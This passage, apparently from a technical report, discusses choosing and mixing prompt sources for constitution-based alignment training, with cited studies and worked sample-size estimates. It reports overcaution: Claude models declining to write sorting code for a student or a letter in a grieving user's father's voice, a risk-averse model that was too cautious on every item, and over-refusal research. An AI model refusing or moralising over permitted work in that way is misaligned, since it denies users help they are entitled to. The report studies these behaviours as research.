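To measure values, Bhatia and colleagues trained four small base models on either WildChat or Alpaca, then asked them 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics, five times each. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral. On immigration, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training the same model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the average probability of a supportive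 answer by 0.15.

The choice of dataset changed the models' stances, but the prompts may not be the reason. The datasets also differ in their answers, and WildChat supplied more than five times as many training examples. In a sample of WildChat items on these topics, 72 percent were neutral, and most of those were refusals, which the researchers trace to GPT-3.5. In Alpaca, 67 percent were supportive. The models probably learned their stances from these answers. Constitutional training would replace the answers, which might remove much of the difference.

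### Experiments that keep the prompts and change the judgments

Several experiments kept the prompts fixed and changed something else. The public-constitution project changed the principles. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined what people's choices between answers reward, and found that Chatbot Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37 percent without reducing general performance. The votes are therefore a poor guide for training on a principle about harm, even if the prompts are useful.

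Bhatia and colleagues made the most controlled comparison of this kind. After the first round of training, they trained models on the human preferences in HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. The models' stances changed little because the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style.

The researchers then took 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets and had a model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one model to prefer the supporting answers and another, on the same prompts, to prefer the opposing ones. With direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on the pairs without a separate preference model, support for abortion rose by 0.84 in the first model and opposition rose by 0.90 in the second.

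This is strong evidence that the judgments determine the direction of training and that the answers need to differ. It doesn't show that prompts are interchangeable, because the researchers selected these prompts for their relevance to the topics. The two models would have disagreed little on a set of coding questions.

The training method matters too. The researchers repeated the experiment with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which relies on a preference model's scores, as the last stage of constitutional training does. The abortion stances moved by no more than 0.01 in either direction. PPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, and loosening the penalty allowed larger changes. An experiment that swapped prompt sources under a strong penalty might therefore find no effect, regardless of the prompts.

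### How to isolate the source

None of these experiments keeps the constitution fixed and changes only the source of the prompts. A direct test would use one constitution and one base model, and train a separate copy of the model for each source on 20,000 logged, crowdworker or model-generated prompts. The same models would write and judge the answers for every copy, and each copy would get the same amount of training. Three runs per source, with different random seeds, would show how much results vary by chance.

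A second version should match the sources by principle. If 400 of the generated prompts involve privacy, the other two sets should each have 400 that do, with a similar range of difficulty. The first version measures the effect of picking a source without this matching, while the second measures whether real users' wording and circumstances matter once each principle has enough prompts. If a difference appears in the first version but not the second, the developer can fix it by adding prompts for the neglected principles. If the difference remains in the second version, the choice of source matters even when the principles are equally covered.

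The test questions should come from all three sources, because a model trained on generated dilemmas may do best on other generated dilemmas. That gives nine combinations of training source and test source for each principle. The researchers should also include long conversations and ask people who know nothing about the training sets to judge a sample of the answers.

Each model would have to answer about 900 questions on a principle to give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 80 to 85 percent in how often the model follows that principle, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The researchers should score the models after the stage that trains them on revised answers and again after reinforcement learning, since a source could have a visible effect in only one of these stages.

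## Combining the sources and checking the result

A developer can use each source to fill gaps in the others. They can combine sources within a single prompt, for example by taking the subject from a logged conversation and having a model write the message. The developer can also collect finished prompts from each source and decide how many of each to use.

### Seeding a generator with values from real traffic

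In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated prompts from values taken from real conversations. They wanted to find contradictions and gaps in model specifications, which some developers use as a constitution. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's answers. For each pair, they asked a model to write a user's question that would force an assistant to trade one value off against the other. For example, "task adherence" and "business optimization" led to a request for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely cut IT costs by half. The user wanted no caveats and had 30 minutes until the presentation.

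Many of the first versions were too neutral to be difficult. One asked for the model's favourite piece of music, and few users would mind if it declined to name one. So the researchers had the model rewrite each question twice, once with the user leaning heavily towards one value and once towards the other. This would have tripled the 150,000 questions to 450,000, but over 410,000 remained after the team removed refusals and incomplete attempts.

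Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of the scenarios, because the models differed in style and in their most common subjects. Using several generators balances out such differences but doesn't fill a gap that all the generators share. Requests with a high biological or chemical risk are scarce in the dataset because safety measures blocked many attempts to write them.

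The team then had 12 models answer the questions and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement. A developer could filter training prompts the same way to find those that produce different answers. But the 12 models came from four companies, and a single model's answers to the same question will probably differ less, so a developer should run the filter on several answers from the model in training.

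Random pairing discards information about how often values come up. Every value appears in about 91 of the 150,000 pairs, whether it is as common in Claude's traffic as helpfulness or as rare as filial piety. This is a good way to look for holes in a specification, but the result doesn't show which conflicts people actually have. Any given conflict is also likely to be missing, because the 150,000 draws cover fewer than 3 percent of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs of the 3,307 values.

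Poole and Jahanbakhsh were more selective with their 1,501 scenarios, pairing only values from different groups in Schwartz's scheme, where a real conflict is more likely. This gave them 132 pairs with about a dozen scenarios each. A developer with a log could also draw pairs in proportion to how often both values come up in the same conversation, with a minimum for rare pairs. Since Huang's list comes from Claude's own answers, the developer would still have to add values Claude leaves out, much as Wingate and colleagues asked faith communities for questions their filters might have missed.

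### Putting chosen issues into real requests

For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) kept the wording of real requests and changed the subject. They wanted to measure issue bias, a model's consistent tendency to take one side of an issue, in responses to writing requests. Most earlier tests used multiple-choice questions, which hardly resemble what people type.

The researchers collected 1.77 million opening messages from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT, PRISM and Anthropic's helpfulness data. The last two are crowdworker collections, so the benchmark already mixes sources. Language and keyword filters cut the messages to 408,100, and GPT-4 picked out 32,100 about political issues. The researchers grouped similar messages, discarded groups that were spam or very toxic, and took one issue from each of the 212 groups they kept. The issues range from AI regulation to the Yugoslav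 Wars. Each has neutral, positive and negative wordings, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad".

To make the templates, four graduate students worked through 8,700 requests for writing help. They replaced the issue with a placeholder, cut any slant and other details tied to the issue, and left the rest unchanged, including the spelling. A request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a template for a "poeem" about any issue. The students produced 3,916 different templates, and combining each with all 212 issues and three wordings gives 2,490,576 prompts.

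Röttger and colleagues tested eight models on a subset of these prompts. With neutral wording, every model had a majority stance (for, against or neutral) on more than 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had a majority stance on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those 180 the stance was for or against.

Although IssueBench is a test, a developer could build training prompts in the same way for a principle about impartiality. Running one template with opposite wordings shows whether the model writes as readily for one side as for the other. The method suits dilemmas less well because they depend mostly on details, which the students removed from each request. IssueBench also has 11,748 prompts for every issue, regardless of how often people ask about it, and leaves out issues that came up in fewer than 15 similar messages.

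### Having workers repair drafts

Workers can also edit model-written prompts. They can cut any sentence that names the conflict or reduces it to two options, then add awkward details. In a draft about reporting a colleague for theft, the colleague might become a friend with a sick child. A second version could change one fact that should alter the answer, such as by having the colleague steal from a charity.

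Editing model-generated prompts is probably faster than writing new ones, but workers who edit are likely to keep the draft's subject. If the generator never produces prompts about disabled users, workers who only edit its drafts probably won't either. Some workers should therefore write their own prompts before they see any drafts.

### Two thousand prompts with a value tension

Suppose a constitution has a principle about what to do when a user's own values conflict, and the developer wants 2,000 prompts for it. At the WildChat rate of 23 per 10,000 first messages, the developer would have to search about 870,000 messages. The English part of the first release would supply only about 1,100 prompts. Because the rate is based on only 23 cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 730 to 1,650, which is still less than 2,000.

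The developer also won't get all 1,100. Three filtering passes that each keep 90 percent of the good cases leave about 800. If a quarter of those are duplicates or too revealing to use, 600 remain. The developer sets 100 aside for testing and trains on 500.

Crowdworkers write another 500, for about £875 in wages at PRISM's rates. A model generates the remaining 1,000 in similar proportions to the logged prompts. If a third of the logged prompts involve a conflict between work and family, roughly a third of the generated ones should too, with at least ten for each conflict the constitution mentions. A company with a popular chatbot could find all 2,000 in its own traffic, but they would then come only from its own users.

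Collecting the prompts achieves little if the software applies the wrong principles to them. If it draws from 75 principles at random, only about 27 of the 2,000 comparisons will use the principle about conflicting values. Suppose the two answers differ in half of the comparisons on logged and crowdworker prompts, and in 30 percent of those on generated prompts, which often spell out the problem. Only about 11 of the 27 comparisons would then be useful. If the developer instead labels each prompt with its principle and has the software use it, 800 of the 2,000 comparisons would be useful.

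A developer who hasn't labelled the prompts can still change the mixture of sources. The table applies the formula for a principle's training signal to two mixtures. The first stays close to real use, with 90 percent logged prompts, 5 percent crowdworker prompts and 5 percent generated prompts. The second oversamples rare subjects, with 40 percent logged, 20 percent crowdworker and 40 percent generated prompts. Each mixture has 150,000 comparisons, so random drawing uses each of the 75 principles about 2,000 times. All the rates are invented, and the answers are assumed to differ as often as in the previous paragraph.

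| Principle | Logged prompts that raise it | Crowdworker prompts that raise it | Generated prompts that raise it | Useful comparisons, close to use | Useful comparisons, oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing clearly | 90% | 90% | 90% | 882 | 756 |
| Asking for clarification | 10% | 2% | 1% | 91 | 46 |
| Handling conflicting values | 0.2% | 30% | 40% | 29 | 157 |
| Accommodating disabled users | 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 6 | 34 |

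The oversampled mixture gives conflicting values 2,000 × (0.4 × 0.002 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3), or about 157, useful comparisons. The counts for the two rare principles increase about fivefold. Clear writing loses 14 percent of its comparisons but still has enough. Asking for clarification loses half, because crowdworkers rarely write vague prompts and models do so even less often. With logged prompts alone, conflicting values would get two useful comparisons and disabled users one, so drawing even a tenth of the set from other sources makes a large difference.

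### Matching real use or oversampling rare principles

In the oversampled mixture, 22 percent of the prompts contain a conflict between the user's values, nearly a hundred times the share in WildChat. A model trained on this mixture may learn to look for a moral problem in every request. Developers who prefer to match real use worry about this, and point out that more users will notice a fault if it affects common requests.

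Some released models already moralise over ordinary requests. In one of Zhang and colleagues' stress tests, a user needed a Python function to sort a list for an assignment due the next day. Three Claude models offered to help the user learn about sorting instead of providing the code. Other Claude models declined to write a letter in the voice of a grieving user's late father, saying it might blur important boundaries. These are selected examples, and the researchers didn't trace them to the training mixture.

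In one experiment, constitution-based training also made a model too cautious. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes training models on constitutions that depict an agent who avoids risk. The trait carried over to stakes and resources outside the main tests. But one model, Gemma-4-31B, answered without calculating and was too cautious on every item in a set where the favourable gamble was the right choice.

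Oversampling prompts on a subject can also fail to improve a model's performance on it. The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, found that adding code prompts to preference training lowered scores on code tests. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that a prompt's subject didn't reliably match the difference between its paired answers. Sampling almost uniformly from the available prompts was a strong baseline. The developers still capped WildChat, a source of logged prompts, at 35 percent of the mixture, and a footnote suggests they did so after reading many of its prompts.

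The argument for oversampling is that a principle that rarely applies otherwise gets almost no training signal, and mistakes in rare situations can be the most serious. Anthropic's success with its small "difficult advice" set supports using such concentrated data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that, at an earlier stage of training, adding synthetic documents about the situations in the tests worked substantially better than adding general stories about well-behaved AI systems. This also supports targeted data, although training on the tested situations makes it easier to do well on the tests.

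Developers can avoid much of the conflict by adding ordinary prompts that resemble the rare ones. The best evidence comes from research on over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests after safety training. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites work that traces many of these refusals to wording that only sounds risky. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), adding 100 harmless examples to the safety data significantly reduced over-refusal, and attacks on the model still succeeded only 4.0 to 7.3 percent of the time.

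The choice of harmless prompts matters more than their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the cues in harmful training prompts that a model learns to associate with refusing, then generated 248 harmless prompts containing similar cues. These reduced over-refusal far more than about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, which left the models refusing many harmless requests.

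A developer could do the same for dilemmas. For each prompt about whether to tell a dying relative the truth, the set could include one from someone who wants a birthday message for a relative in hospital. That user didn't ask for advice about honesty, so an answer that adds it should lose the comparison. The constitution needs a principle that counts against such answers, such as one against unrequested moral advice, or the feedback model might rate the lecture higher. The experiments measured refusals, so the method may not work as well against moralising.

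The shares can also change during training. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) first trains a specialist model for each task, such as being helpful, harmless or honest. It then trains one general model, repeatedly shifting the emphasis to the task where that model is furthest behind the specialist, either by weighting the task more heavily or by sampling more of its data. This worked better than minimising the total error across tasks. A developer could treat groups of principles as tasks, but each group would need its own specialist and enough prompts to train it.

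A reasonable default is to match the mix of prompts to real use for principles that apply to almost every prompt, and to set a minimum number of useful comparisons for each other principle. The minimum should be higher where a mistake could seriously hurt someone. Rare prompts should be paired with ordinary ones that resemble them.

### Testing on conversations kept out of training

To check whether a model has started to moralise in everyday use, the developer needs a random sample of real conversations not used in training, because a test made of dilemmas can't show this. Splitting the log by user instead of by conversation keeps one person's near-identical requests from ending up in both the training and test sets.

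*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses such conversations. The researchers cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction 84 percent of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the existing tests, which use prompts that earlier models had handled badly. The model also showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use.

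The method still made some large errors. For example, it predicted that web search would be used as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the rates would not change.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same approach with about 100,000 public WildChat conversations in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* On average, the predicted fault rates were within a factor of about three of the rates in real use, even though the conversations were old. The errors were much larger for faults tied to agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

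A developer can add unrequested moral advice to the list of faults and compare how often it appears before and after constitutional training. Principles that rarely apply need a second test set of prompts selected to involve them, because 100,000 random first messages would contain only about 230 value tensions. The 100 logged dilemmas set aside in the example would be enough to detect a large failure but not a small improvement.

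### Comparing results by source

The developer should report results separately for each source of test prompts, because an average can hide poor answers to prompts from one source. Overall rankings may not reveal those answers either. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by how often a judge found any misaligned behaviour in their answers to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models also scored by Petri, which uses generated conversations, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll warn that both rankings may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts. Two models could rank the same way on both tests and still differ in how well they respect a user's autonomy.

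Retraining the model several times, leaving out a different source each time, shows what each source contributes. This is expensive, but a small model may be enough to reveal a large effect. Developers should also mix the sources from the start of training. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama model on WildChat, its rate of neutral answers on immigration came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. If a developer uses one source after another, the first might have more influence than its share of the data suggests.

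### Finding principles without prompts

Before training, the developer can have a model check every prompt against every principle and count the matches. People should check a sample of the model's labels, because models often disagree about how principles apply. When Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether 5,000 answers complied with OpenAI's specification, each pair of judges agreed on only 68 to 77 percent of them.

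A fault in the constitution can look like a shortage of prompts. The judges faulted all five of OpenAI's models in 1.1 percent of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1 percent of the scenarios where the models disagreed most. In some of these cases, two principles contradicted each other. For example, a model that refused a risky but possibly legitimate research request failed to assume good intentions, while a model that answered it broke a safety rule. The developer has to rewrite the constitution to fix this, because more prompts for either principle wouldn't resolve the contradiction.

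If a principle still has no prompts, the developer can estimate how much the model learns about it from training on the others. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) pairs each training prompt with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool of principles, then tests the model on principles that were not used in training. A developer could adapt this test by leaving out one principle that has plenty of prompts and checking how well the trained model follows it. However, the paper's method gives the model the new principles along with the question, and a model that has to follow its constitution without having it in the prompt would probably do worse.

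### Asking people whether the prompts are realistic

People can judge realism by picking the prompt that a real user sent from an unlabelled pair, one logged and one from another source. If they are right about half the time, they can't tell the difference. With 400 pairs, a result above 55 percent is unlikely to be chance. They should also see prompts in batches of 20 or so, which makes repeated habits easier to notice. The judges should include people the principle is meant to protect. For example, a blind user will notice sooner than a researcher if a prompt describes something that no screen reader does.

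An unrealistic prompt, such as Anthropic's question about machine screws in pasta, can still be useful. The developer should therefore use the judgments to decide which prompts to rewrite, without deleting every prompt that fails.

### Publishing a record of the prompt set

Developers can report their prompt sources in detail. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces the published prompt counts for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. In preference training for the largest model, three groups of WildChat prompts make up 112,602 of about 378,000 prompts, or 30 percent. Outside researchers used this information to build a benchmark for methods that detect whether a text was in a model's training data.

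The filters belong in the record too. Williams and colleagues state that they used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve models. They left out temporary chats, employees' chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, and they note that their estimates best describe the traffic that remained. For the 2,000 prompts in the example, a record could look like this:

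| | Logged | Crowdworker | Model-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 500 (25%) | 500 (25%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Consent basis | WildChat's two consent screens | Agreement to write for training, with payment | None needed if no private logs went into the generator |
| Filters | Three passes for relevance, then duplicates and revealing details | Templates, near-copies and text written with AI | Near-copies and drafts that judges found unrealistic |
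| Known gaps | People who never used the chatbot; conflicts that appear after the first message | People who don't do paid online tasks | Subjects the generator refused or never proposed |

The developer should also report each source's share of the prompts for each principle, because a set that is 25 percent logged overall could still rely entirely on generated prompts for disability or faith. Prompts with a mixed history need their own labels, such as "generated, then edited by a worker" or "logged, then rewritten for privacy". The developer can publish these shares and labels without releasing any prompts.
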